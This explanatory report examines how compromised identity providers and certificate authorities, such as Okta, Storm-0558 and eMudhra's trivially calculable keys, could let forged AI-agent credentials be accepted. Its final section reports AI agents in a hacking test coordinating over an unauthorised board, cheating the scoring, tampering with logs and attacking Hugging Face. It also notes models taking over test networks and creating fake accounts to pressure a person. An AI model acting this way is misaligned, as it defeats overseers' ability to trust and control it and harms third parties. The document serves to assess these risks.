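ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Vishing to Impersonate IT Staff* (2026) summarises findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, on attacks against identity providers' customers. A caller pretended to work for the victim's IT department and sent the victim to a fake page to "update" their login settings. The page captured the victim's password and login code. The caller used them immediately, then registered another device to log in again later. One group used Okta accounts obtained this way to download files from the victims' Microsoft storage.

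A human caller adjusted the fake page on each call to match what the victim expected to see. Silent Push, a company that sells threat intelligence, named in its *Special Alert* more than 100 organisations that the attackers had targeted or prepared to target in a single month. The list does not show how many attacks succeeded. Silent Push reported in June that the group was still active. Williams (2026) noted in *Okta users warned as ShinyHunters expand vishing wave* that a separate group might be using the same methods.

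Applications accepted these logins as genuine, just as they had accepted the ones Storm-0558 forged. But each deception gave the attackers only one person's access, and the employer could end it by closing that account and removing the new device. That access could still be very wide, because one account may open every application the person uses. Google blamed deception, not a product flaw, and recommended hardware keys or passkeys, which will not work on a fake site. These would have protected the people who took the calls in 2026, but not the victims of Storm-0558, because that group did not need its victims' logins.

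### Customers often noticed before the provider

The table compares the four cases in which attackers are known to have abused signing keys or support systems.

| Case | Start of the known intrusion | First warning | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Spring 2020 | December 2020 | FireEye, a security company that used Orion |
| Okta, 2022 | 16 January | 20 January | Okta |
| Storm-0558 | 15 May 2023 or earlier | 15 June 2023 | The State Department |
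| Okta, 2023 | 28 September | 29 September | 1Password |

Customers gave the first warning in three of the four attacks. In the other, Okta spotted the intruder but misjudged the danger, and its customers learned of the intrusion from the attackers two months later. In the 2023 attack on Okta, by the companies' accounts, four of the five customers whose sessions were hijacked noticed something wrong before Okta told them. Someone outside Microsoft found the Entra flaw.

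Customers have an advantage in detecting forged or stolen tokens. Such a token looks valid to the provider, but a customer can tell that a login from Malaysia did not come from its administrator. The providers were also slow to believe customers' reports. Microsoft took ten days after the State Department's call to work out that someone was signing tokens with its key, and Okta took 17 days after 1Password's report to find the compromised account. Both first looked for a fault on the customer's side, where most such problems originate.

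These cases probably make providers look worse than they are, since a provider that stops an intruder early may have nothing to announce. They also make customers look more watchful than most are. The customers that raised the alarm were security companies and a foreign ministry with a premium licence and its own detection rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed their mailbox logs in such detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. If a gated agent web relied on shops to notice forged agents, its customers would be much less watchful than these.

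### The case for central providers

The best argument for large identity providers is that most organisations would manage logins worse themselves. Without single sign-on, every application would keep its own passwords, and a company would have to close a departing employee's accounts one at a time. If each company ran its own login server, it would have to protect its own signing key. The SolarWinds attackers stole such keys from servers that victims, including federal agencies, ran themselves.

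A central provider can also repair a fault for everyone at once. Microsoft closed the Entra flaw in three days without asking customers to install anything. Fixing the same flaw on thousands of separate servers would have taken far longer, and some owners would never have installed the update. The Board criticized Microsoft, but it recommended better practices for the large providers and did not advise anyone to go back to running their own logins. It pointed out that each practice was already in use at one or more of those providers.

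Centralising logins probably makes break-ins less common, although none of these cases shows how often self-run login servers fail. It probably also makes the worst break-ins much larger. An attacker who stole a key in the SolarWinds campaign could impersonate the users of one organisation, whereas Storm-0558 could choose from almost all of Microsoft's email customers.

Customers also have less recourse against an identity provider than browser makers have against a certificate authority. The State Department could not drop Microsoft as Mozilla had dropped DigiNotar, because Microsoft ran the mailboxes as well as the logins. Microsoft left its mistaken explanation uncorrected for months. The Board could question the company and publish recommendations, but nobody could stop accepting Microsoft's tokens on behalf of everyone who relied on them.

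## 2025 and 2026: credentials for AI agents and who issues them

Microsoft and Okta now offer identities for AI agents as well as logins for people. Visa vouches for shopping agents, Cloudflare checks those agents' signatures, and other companies have their own schemes. The schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the agent, and an attacker who compromised that party could get a false agent accepted.

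### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, lets an agent identify itself to a website by signing its requests. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, names Cloudflare, the website host Vercel and the agent infrastructure provider Browserbase as companies behind the proposal. Cloudflare calls agents it can recognise by such a signature "signed agents".

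A request goes through three steps:

1. The platform that runs the agent signs the request with its private key.
2. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, looks up the platform's public key and checks the signature.
3. The website decides whether it wants to admit agents from that platform.

The signature works from any network address, so an agent keeps its identity when it moves to another machine. But the signature identifies only the platform, not the person using the agent. A thief with the platform's private key could pass off any software as one of the platform's agents. An intruder at Cloudflare could make the company's software approve requests without a valid signature at every website that leaves the check to Cloudflare.

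Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also uses signed requests, but Visa vets the agents and hosts the directory of their public keys. If an intruder added a key to that directory, Cloudflare's software would fetch the key, find that it matched the signature on the intruder's requests, and treat the false agent as one Visa had approved. The intruder would not have to steal an agent's key or pass the vetting.

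A false directory entry should be easier to cancel than DigiNotar's forged certificates were, because a key in a directory works only while the directory supplies it or a verifier keeps a stored copy. Visa could compare the directory with its enrolment records and delete any key that did not belong. However, an intruder who controlled the directory's server could send the false key to verifiers while hiding it from Visa's staff, much as a dishonest operator of a Certificate Transparency log could show different entries to different people.

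### Proof that the user approved a payment

A shop may also want to know whether the agent's user agreed to a purchase. South describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this in two steps. An Intent Mandate is a signed record of the user's general instruction, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a particular purchase. If the user has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, as long as the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

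These mandates often rely on credentials that tie a signature to the user's identity. Someone who broke into the issuer could tie their own key to another person's name. The shop would then have what looked like sound proof that the victim had ordered the goods, and the victim would have trouble disputing it.

KYAPay, another payment protocol, is for agents using a service where their user has no account. It extends the identity checks that banks make on their customers to agents, and puts the results and payment information in a signed token so that the agent can register and pay in one step. This would also help an intruder who could sign the tokens, because the service would have no earlier record of the customer to compare with the false identity.

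### Agents inside companies

Most agents that work for a company need access to its files, customer records and internal systems. South lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Okta's AIM among the products that let a company register, approve and audit these agents much as it does its employees.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to update a customer's record. In the arrangement that South recommends, the request would go roughly as follows:

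1. The employee logs in through the company's identity provider and allows the agent to act for them.
2. The provider signs a token that names both the employee and the agent.
3. The agent sends the token with its request to a gateway in front of the customer database.
4. The gateway checks the signature against the provider's public key, then asks a separate policy service whether this agent may make this change for this employee.
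5. If the answer is yes, the gateway passes on the request and records both names.

Many current systems record only the employee, so nobody can tell later whether the person or the agent made a change. Naming both would fix that, as long as the identity provider can be trusted. An intruder who could sign the provider's tokens could name any employee and any agent, and investigators using the gateway's records would then suspect a person and an agent that had nothing to do with the change.

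The gateway is also worth attacking. Older systems often cannot read the new tokens, so the gateway may exchange a token for a plain access key that they accept. A gateway that serves many systems could therefore accumulate a store of keys like the store of tokens intruders took from Salesloft.

No single company's design dominates this market. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that the products used incompatible credential formats and relied on different roots of trust. This limits where a false agent from one issuer could be accepted. South warns against fragmentation, however, because developers have to connect to each system separately and each has its own weaknesses. A common standard would remove much of that work, but it would also let credentials from a compromised issuer be accepted in more places.

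### What each party could forge, block or reveal

The table lists what an intruder could do at each point where verifiers rely on someone else. The entries are inferences from how these parties work, not records of actual attacks. A registry here means a service that helps people and agents find other agents. A content delivery network is a company, such as Cloudflare, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors.

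| Trust point | Could forge | Could block | Could reveal | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key directory | An entry for a false agent's key | Any listed agent, by withholding its key | Which services check which agents | One host can serve a whole scheme, as Visa does |
| Registry | A record that leads to a false agent | An agent, by removing its record | Who is looking for which agent | Many separate registries, with proposals to link them |
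| Payment network | Approval of a false agent | An agent or its payments | What people buy and where | Each network controls its own scheme |
| Identity provider | Tokens for any agent or user of a customer | Logins to every connected application | Who uses which application | Okta alone had over 18,000 customers in 2023 |
| Content delivery network | A passed check for an unsigned request | Agents at every website it protects | Traffic between agents and websites | One company can check agents for many websites |
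| Attestation service | Approval of a machine running other software | Genuine machines | Which machines run which software | Most evidence traces back to a few chip makers, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia |

Counting the companies in each row would understate the concentration, because some companies appear in several rows. Microsoft runs an identity provider and an attestation service, and signs statements that particular machines are in its data centres. Cloudflare filters traffic and helps develop the signatures it checks. A company's systems may have separate keys and staff, so a break-in at one need not reach the others. But this separation can fail, as it did when Storm-0558 used a key for consumer accounts to open business email.

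An intruder's target would depend on their aim. Someone who wanted to enter one shop could try to add a key to Visa's directory, while someone who wanted to learn which agents a company used might prefer to watch a registry without forging anything, since a forgery could expose the break-in.

### Designs that assume an honest issuer

Researchers have proposed stronger credentials that cover what an agent can do as well as who runs it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) addresses the problem that an agent can acquire new tools after an issuer has certified it. The proposed certificate contains the name of the agent's model and a hash of the agent's tool list. Before granting access, the verifier hashes the agent's current list and refuses access if the hashes differ. An agent can certify sub-agents but cannot give them wider permissions than its own.

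Zhou tested the design on a five-agent research assistant. The design detected all seven staged attacks, including a tampered tool and an agent running a different model from the one in its certificate. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs.

The verifier can also rerun some of the agent's work on the certified model and compare the results. If an agent departs from that model in a share ε of its outputs, and the verifier checks n outputs at random, the agent passes every check with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting a tolerated risk of error, α, as the lowest value of this probability gives Zhou's limit:

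ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With 100 checks and a 5% risk of error, an agent that passes has probably departed from its certified model in no more than about 3% of its outputs.

This limit does not cover an agent whose certificate is itself false. Zhou's attacker can control the network, take over a number of agents and create new ones, but cannot compromise a certificate authority (CA), a person or an organisation. If the attacker could compromise a CA, the CA would sign a certificate that listed the malicious agent's real tools and model, so the hashes would match. The reruns would match too, because they compare the agent with whatever model the certificate names.

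Zhou acknowledges the assumption and refers to the usual protections for CAs, including Certificate Transparency logs, short certificate lifetimes and requiring several parties to take part in issuing a certificate. These would help, but the tests did not include them as defences against a dishonest CA.

*AgentDID* makes a similar assumption, although its full title describes the authentication as "trustless". Each agent has an identifier on a blockchain, so no single company controls the list of identifiers. When two agents meet, one can also challenge the other to prove its current state, such as its workload. The paper's security definition requires that an honest verifier have only a negligible chance of accepting a false identity or state, even if an attacker corrupts the network and any number of agents.

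The blockchain removes the need to trust whoever maintains the names, but an issuer still signs the credentials that describe an agent's permissions and capabilities. A verifier must trust this issuer to determine what an agent may do, and the paper assumes that both the issuer and whoever creates the agent's keys behave correctly.

### Designs without a single authority

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* deals with a compromised certificate authority (CA) more directly. Each organisation runs its own CA and exchanges public keys with its partners, so there is no common root. A verifier rejects any certificate in which one organisation's CA vouches for another's agent. This check stopped every simulated attack that used such a certificate. Without it, 75% of the attacks still failed, but only because the AI models happened to refuse the requests.

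A thief who stole one organisation's CA key would still control most of what that organisation's partners rely on. The CA writes the approved model, tools and instructions into each agent's identity token, so the thief could issue a token that lists a malicious agent's real configuration as approved. In the simulation, the same key also signs the organisation's log of agent actions, so the thief could forge a log that passed every check.

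Partners would then have to notice the theft and stop accepting the organisation's agents. The design cannot detect stolen keys by itself and has no public certificate logs. Its recovery time had not been tested. The simulation ran all eight organisations in a single program, so it did not measure how quickly a revocation would reach separate companies.

The number of direct agreements also grows quickly. If every organisation exchanges keys with every other, eight organisations need 28 exchanges and a thousand need 499,500. A group of universities or suppliers can manage direct agreements, but a shop cannot make one with every organisation whose agents might visit. It would probably pay an intermediary to decide which CAs to accept, which would make the intermediary a central authority of another kind.

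*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the NANDA index as an intermediary for a much larger network, partly so that agents can find one another without maintaining links between every pair. The index returns a short signed record that points to a longer document about the agent, called AgentFacts. Credential issuers sign the claims in that document, and each verifier can choose which issuers to accept.

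A verifier can also require, for example, two independent audits, so that an attacker would have to compromise both. Raskar and colleagues mention this option in one sentence and report no test of it. The audits would also have to be independent in practice, and in the sample AgentFacts document, Salesforce both provides the agent and issues its certification.

One of the faster routes in the design lets a client connect using only the index's short record, without reading any audits. An intruder who controlled the index's signing key could then send the client to a false agent without compromising any credential issuer. Requiring two audits would not protect a client that connects this way.

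The index could also reveal which clients are looking for which agents. Raskar and colleagues offer an optional route in which a third party hosts the AgentFacts document, so the client does not have to contact the agent's own servers. They estimate this adds 30 to 60 milliseconds. The client would still have to trust the third party not to record its requests.

### What the OpenID Foundation and NIST recommend

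The OpenID Foundation's white paper mainly discusses compromised agents. If an agent's identity may have been stolen, the paper recommends deleting that identity at the identity provider, which then notifies every connected service. Cancelling only the current token could leave the agent's registration in place for an attacker to use later.

Even an honest provider may not be able to stop an agent's sub-agents quickly. Some types of token let an agent create a more restricted copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. If the user later withdraws permission, there is no clear way to cancel every copy at once. South suggests limiting how many operations each credential allows, to reduce the damage done if cancellation is delayed.

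These measures depend on the provider. An intruder who controlled it could leave a malicious agent unreported or tell every service to delete an honest one.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but does not discuss what to do if the issuer is compromised. The first stage of the project covers only agents that companies use internally, where they have more control. The paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, although these are the agents a gated web would most need to assess.

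The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The agency's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still collecting comments on the project when it updated its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the responses but had not yet drafted a project description.

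NIST addresses issuer compromise in its work on logins, which Booth and colleagues plan to apply to agents. The draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) responds to recent attacks on large cloud providers. It recommends limiting how widely services trust each signing key, and including in every token which service it is for and what it permits. The recommended lifetime of a key depends partly on whether it serves more than one customer.

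Such limits could have stopped Storm-0558 from using a consumer key to access business email, if Microsoft's software had enforced them. They would apply equally well to keys that sign agents' tokens. But Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote the draft for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and following it is voluntary unless another rule or contract requires it. The consultancy KPMG reports that guidance tailored to AI agents will follow.

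### How much of the web is gated today

By late 2026, some shops and company systems check agents' credentials, but an agent can use most of the web without any. Many agents work through an ordinary browser, clicking and typing as a person would. South considers it nearly impossible for a website to tell such an agent's actions from its user's.

NIST reported in 2026 that sharing passwords with agents had quickly become common, both at home and at work. An agent that runs on an employee's computer may use the employee's account. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on separate credentials for agents that would be tied to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

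Companies have more control over their own agents, but Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give them separate identities. A company that cannot tell its own agents apart would struggle to give an outside verifier reliable information about them.

Some agents have credentials that reveal almost nothing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is widely used to connect AI models to outside tools and data, originally had no authentication. Later versions let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials automatically. South warns that such a registration may not be traceable to a real developer or organisation. The server can recognise the program when it returns, but nobody has vouched for it.

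Many websites try to block bots, which can also lock out legitimate agents. South thinks signed requests could produce a two-tier web, in which identified agents get more access than anonymous ones. But until websites can reliably tell agents from people, a rejected agent can often return using a browser and someone else's password.

A rogue AI with someone's password could therefore log in to many services today without compromising an issuer. A false credential would be more useful where it gave the AI extra privileges, such as being treated as an approved buyer by a shop that recognises Visa's agents. It would become much more useful if websites stopped letting agents log in the same way people do.

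## October 2026: the eMudhra signing keys that anyone could calculate

Most designs for agent credentials assume that a certificate authority (CA) keeps its private keys secret. On 17 October 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne told the browser makers that anyone could calculate eight private keys at eMudhra, an Indian CA, from the intermediate certificates they belonged to. Six of the keys were for websites and two were for signing software. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public information page about the incident, says that Wayne proved this by signing a short message with each key.

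### How to find a private key by counting

The eight keys used P-384, a standard elliptic curve. A fixed rule lets software add any two points on the curve to get another point on it. Everyone who uses P-384 starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a whole number, d, and the public key, Q, is the sum of d copies of G:

Q = dG

Software can calculate Q quickly even when d is enormous. It doubles G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, and 383 doublings supply every piece it needs for a 384-bit number. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for calculating d from Q. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) puts the number of possible P-384 private keys at roughly 10^115, which is far too many to try. Even the best known general method would take about 2^192 steps.

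This protection depends on d being a large random number. In each of eMudhra's eight keys, 47 of the 48 bytes were zeros, so d was below 256. An attacker could find d by calculating G, 2G, 3G and so on, and comparing each point with the public key in the certificate. For one of the website intermediates, the fourth point matched, because d was 4. The other website keys were 56, 115, 155, 156 and 230, and the software-signing keys were 66 and 237, so calculating the first 237 points is enough to find all eight. Helme recovered them on a laptop in less than a second. He said an AI agent later did the same from a single prompt (Otto, 2026, *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*).

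The certificates looked normal because the point 4G lies on the curve and its coordinates look as random as any other point's. Checking a certificate's format therefore doesn't reveal the problem, and somebody has to try small values of d to find it.

Browser makers could easily add that test, but it would catch only this mistake. For example, if a faulty script had derived each key from the date and time, d would have been too large to find by counting up from 1, but an attacker who guessed how the script worked could still have reproduced the key.

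### What went wrong at the key ceremony

A CA creates its most important keys at a key ceremony, a scripted session in which staff follow an agreed procedure. eMudhra held this one on 30 April 2025. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's explanations, which give roughly this sequence:

1. eMudhra's hardware security module, the tamper-resistant device that holds its keys, generated a sound key pair for each intermediate.
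2. eMudhra planned to move the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who needed their data to stay in a particular region. As a rehearsal, the script encrypted each private key for transport, decrypted it and loaded it back into the module.
3. The module now held two key objects with the same label for each intermediate. eMudhra did not realise that they contained different data.
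4. The certificate requests used the second, weak object. eMudhra's root signed the resulting certificates, and the company sent the same requests to another CA, Sectigo.

Sectigo, formerly Comodo CA, signed its own certificates for the eight keys in May 2025, bringing the total to 16 certificates. Programs that trusted Sectigo's root would therefore accept the weak keys even if they had never trusted eMudhra.

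The company's explanations differ slightly. In an early comment, someone who was apparently an employee said that a flaw in the code had created a second pair of keys. The company later described the weak objects to Google as re-imported copies. Hochstein observes that nobody yet seems to fully understand how a weak key came from a sound one. Antipov (2026) adds in a Russian news report, *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*, that eMudhra had not published the script.

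Hochstein points out that both the regional requirement and the rehearsal were meant to make the system safer. Each added a step, and the extra steps made the error possible. The original keys were sound, so a simple comparison of their public keys with those in the finished certificates would have revealed the mismatch that day.

Nobody made that comparison in time. eMudhra said the fault also got through two independent audits (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

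eMudhra may have had a warning in 2025. *eMudhra*, the incident's public record on Mozilla's bug tracker, links to a report from that year about the company's revocation lists. eMudhra had signed the lists for a new set of intermediates with the wrong private keys, so the signatures failed. In an explanation hosted by Mozilla, it blamed a lack of strict checks on which key it was using. Two different keys under one label could produce this fault. If these were the intermediates from the April ceremony, eMudhra ran into the duplicate keys in 2025 without recognising the danger.

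eMudhra hired KPMG to investigate and promised a full root-cause report. Hochstein was still waiting for the findings on 1 November, and Mozilla's record of the incident was still open on 10 November.

### 535 days of exposure

The keys were exposed for 535 days, from the ceremony to the first browser blocks. In that time, anyone who had one of the certificates could calculate its private key and sign a certificate for any website. Without Wayne's report, the danger could have lasted much longer, because the intermediates from eMudhra's root were not due to expire until April 2040.

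There was no break-in to investigate, so nobody could narrow down when an attacker might have calculated the keys.

India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, had seen no malicious use of the keys by 21 October, and eMudhra said it had found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because calculating the keys leaves no trace at the CA and a forged certificate may be sent only to the program it is meant to deceive.

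### How quickly browsers and other software responded

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and Mozilla's public announcement, Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, give the times of the first reports. The table adds the later steps.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 17 October | The report reaches Chrome's team at 18:05 UTC and Mozilla at 20:06. Chrome blocks the eight keys that evening, and Firefox completes its block by 22:59. |
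| 19 October | Apple blocks the intermediates. Maintainers of other trust stores receive a private warning. |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks the intermediates. Mozilla announces the problem publicly and removes the eMudhra root that signed them from its trust store. |
| By 22 October | Go, Node.js, Python's certifi package and several Linux distributions have released updates. |
| 27 October | Chrome is removing the same root. |

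Mozilla blocked the certificates less than three hours after the report. Firefox and Chrome fetch their block lists separately from the browser, so users did not have to install an update or restart. Chrome blocked the public keys instead of listing individual certificates, which also blocked Sectigo's versions. eMudhra said it revoked its own certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

Acting quickly was easier because, according to eMudhra, none of the eight intermediates had ever issued a certificate to a customer, so blocking them cut off no legitimate websites. If the weak keys had been the ones eMudhra used every day, browser makers would have had to choose, as they did with DigiNotar, between leaving users exposed and locking them out of legitimate websites.

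Removing the root affected honest websites, because eMudhra had issued other certificates under it. Jackson warned that some servers would be unavailable to programs using Mozilla's trust store until the servers changed certificates. Mozilla later received reports that two Indian government sites, including one for registering small businesses, would not load, and it linked both to the eMudhra case. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) cites government sources who called the effect on Indian websites limited and temporary.

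### Why browsers were safer than other programs

Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox require Certificate Transparency (CT), so they would have rejected a forged certificate that was not in the public logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* reports that the logs contain no certificates from the eight intermediates for the period of exposure. Since these intermediates had no customers, even one entry would have been suspicious.

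This is strong evidence that nobody used the keys against up-to-date desktop browsers. It is weaker for Firefox on Android, which did not require CT until late 2025. It does not show whether anyone used the two software-signing keys, because CT covers website certificates. CERT-In warned that an attacker could use forged certificates to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher.

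Most other programs had neither of the browsers' defences. Helme names curl, a tool for downloading files, and programs written in Python, Node.js, Go and Java among the many that, by default, do three things:

- trust whatever roots are listed in a file on the machine;
- accept a certificate without checking whether the CA has revoked it;
- accept a website certificate that has never appeared in a CT log.

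For these programs, eMudhra's revocations changed nothing. Someone had to replace the list of roots or update the software that read it.

Many developers install tools by downloading a script and running it with no check except the website's certificate. An attacker who diverted that download could have supplied a different script, and the machine would have run it. Automated systems that build and publish software are especially attractive targets because they often hold passwords and signing keys for other services.

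One computer can also contain several lists of roots. The operating system, Python's certifi package and Node.js each have their own, and Python's installer, pip, needed a separate update. An administrator who updated only the operating system could therefore leave other programs on the same machine exposed.

A container packages an application with the files it needs, often including a list of roots. To update that list, the container's owner has to rebuild the container and replace every running copy. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where these lists are. He expected old releases, forgotten containers and embedded devices to stay exposed longest.

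### How a forged website could deceive an AI agent

AI agents often connect through the programs that were slow to gain protection, such as Python, Node.js and curl. An agent that does this relies on the program's list of trusted roots and goes without CT checks. An agent that uses an up-to-date Chrome browser is better protected.

Suppose an agent were buying something from an online shop. An attacker on the same network could divert its connection to a false website that had a certificate signed by one of eMudhra's weak keys. If the agent's software accepted the certificate, the agent might send the site a login token or payment details, and the site could send back altered prices or malicious instructions. This is an inference from how the software works, since nobody has reported such an attack on an agent.

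The weak keys did not let anyone forge an agent's credential. A shop that recognises Visa's agents looks for a key in Visa's directory, and eMudhra's signature on a certificate would not add a key to that directory.

Verifiers also download keys over the web, however, which creates an indirect risk. If a shop's software accepted a forged certificate for the directory's address, an attacker who diverted the download could supply the public key of a false agent. The shop would then admit that agent even though the real directory was intact. The attacker would have to divert each verifier's traffic separately, so this is much harder to do at scale than breaking into the directory.

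### What Cloudflare saw after the disclosure

Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), whose figures Antipov summarises, gives the most detailed evidence about use of the keys. On 21 October Cloudflare began recording connections in which a server presented a certificate signed with one of the weak keys, and it counted some 22,000 attempts in about a week.

Around two-thirds of these connections went to test sites that people had set up to check their defences. Nearly all the others went to servers whose owners had apparently used the weak keys to make certificates for themselves. In the remaining 160 or so, the certificate named somebody else's domain, and some of those domains were for internet-connected household devices. One forged certificate was dated less than an hour after Mozilla's record of the problem became public.

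Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had intercepted traffic in these 160 cases. The certificates seemed to have been installed on the servers themselves, and the wrong names would have caused an error in any program that checked them. But the recording started four days after Wayne's report and covered only connections through Cloudflare's proxy. It could not show what happened during the 535 days before, or rule out an attack on a few targets elsewhere.

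Some of the suspicious certificates were valid for more than two years, although the limit for genuine website certificates was 200 days at the time. A forger can ignore that limit unless the program that receives the certificate enforces it.

Cloudflare also estimated how many visitors still trusted the weak keys by running about 50 million tests through the pages it uses to tell people from bots. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the dangerous certificates. About 30–40% of Android apps that display web pages through a built-in component called WebView accepted them. Automated visitors accepted them more often, and visitors from some large networks did so in more than half of the tests.

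These percentages suggest that automated software remained exposed well after browsers were safe, and Cloudflare found that progress had slowed after the first wave of updates. The percentages do not represent the internet as a whole, because the sample contained far more bots than ordinary traffic does, and they do not measure AI agents separately.

Cloudflare, which has specialist staff, began repairing its most important systems on 19 October, the day before the public announcement. It used AI to help search its source code and found the other potentially vulnerable components within four hours. It finished the priority repairs by 30 October, with a few minor ones still to do. A smaller business that did not know which of its programs contained eMudhra's root would probably take much longer.

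### eMudhra leaves the business

On 22 October eMudhra announced it would stop selling website certificates. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, cited the cost of complying with data and security rules, and competition from CAs that issue free certificates. He said the business brought in only 1% of the company's revenue and that social media had drawn attention to it "out of proportion" to its size. The company's shares had fallen 40% in two days.

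The revenue figure explains why eMudhra could afford to leave, but it is a poor measure of the danger because a CA with few customers can still certify any website. A small issuer of agent credentials would be just as dangerous if many verifiers accepted it.

A small issuer is easier to remove, though. eMudhra agreed to help its customers move to other CAs and to keep its revocation services running until every certificate had expired or been replaced. Google was considering whether Chrome should keep trusting eMudhra's remaining root. India's technology ministry opened an investigation, but also accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering". eMudhra's Indian digital-signature service, which is separate from its website certificates, continued to operate.

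### Identity documents exposed at DigiCert

DigiCert also disclosed a breach in the autumn of 2026, but it exposed identity documents and did not let anyone issue certificates, so browser makers had no forged certificates to block.

A CA may collect such documents to check who is applying for a certificate. Someone who obtained them could try to impersonate the applicant at a bank, or at another CA that accepts the same documents. Replacing the issuer's signing key would not help the people whose documents leaked.

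If issuers of agent credentials check the people behind agents, as KYAPay proposes, they could build up similar files. A thief might then use one issuer's records to get a genuine credential from another issuer in the name of someone who had never run an agent.

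## Late 2026: whether a rogue AI could take control of an issuer

People carried out the break-ins at DigiNotar, Okta and Microsoft. By December 2026, AI systems had taken over well-protected test networks, found flaws in cryptography and created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. A rogue AI could try any of these methods against an issuer, or the issuer could already be using it as a tool. Gaining lasting control of the issuer would be harder than obtaining a few valid signatures.

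### Breaking into the issuer's network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

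The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real issuer should have staff who watch for intruders, but they might not have long to react. The DigiNotar intruder took more than three weeks to go from the company's web servers to the first forged certificate, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours for Zero Energy, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

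To keep control of an issuer, an AI would also have to stay hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives the model 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evasion, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level it calls "Critical", which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

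In July 2026, AI agents also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate closed environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

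Hugging Face does not sign agent credentials, and the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. But the episode shows that agents can divide up an attack and sustain it for days. The agents also targeted the logs, which is a warning for issuers because DigiNotar could not list its forged certificates after an intruder tampered with its records.

### Finding a flaw in the cryptography

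An AI that could calculate an issuer's private key from its public key would not have to enter the network, as eMudhra's weak keys showed. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. RSA is an older signature system in which the public key contains a large number, n, made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor n, or find those primes, can calculate the private key. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that one discovery makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes factoring easier, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

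Major issuers should not be exposed to these attacks. The CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities (CAs) to use RSA keys of at least 2048 bits, and the main standard for signed login tokens sets the same minimum. Some old devices and private systems may still use 1024-bit keys.

The longer keys have a large margin. For the best publicly known factoring method, the work grows roughly in line with

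exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that 2048-bit keys were still out of reach for ordinary computers.

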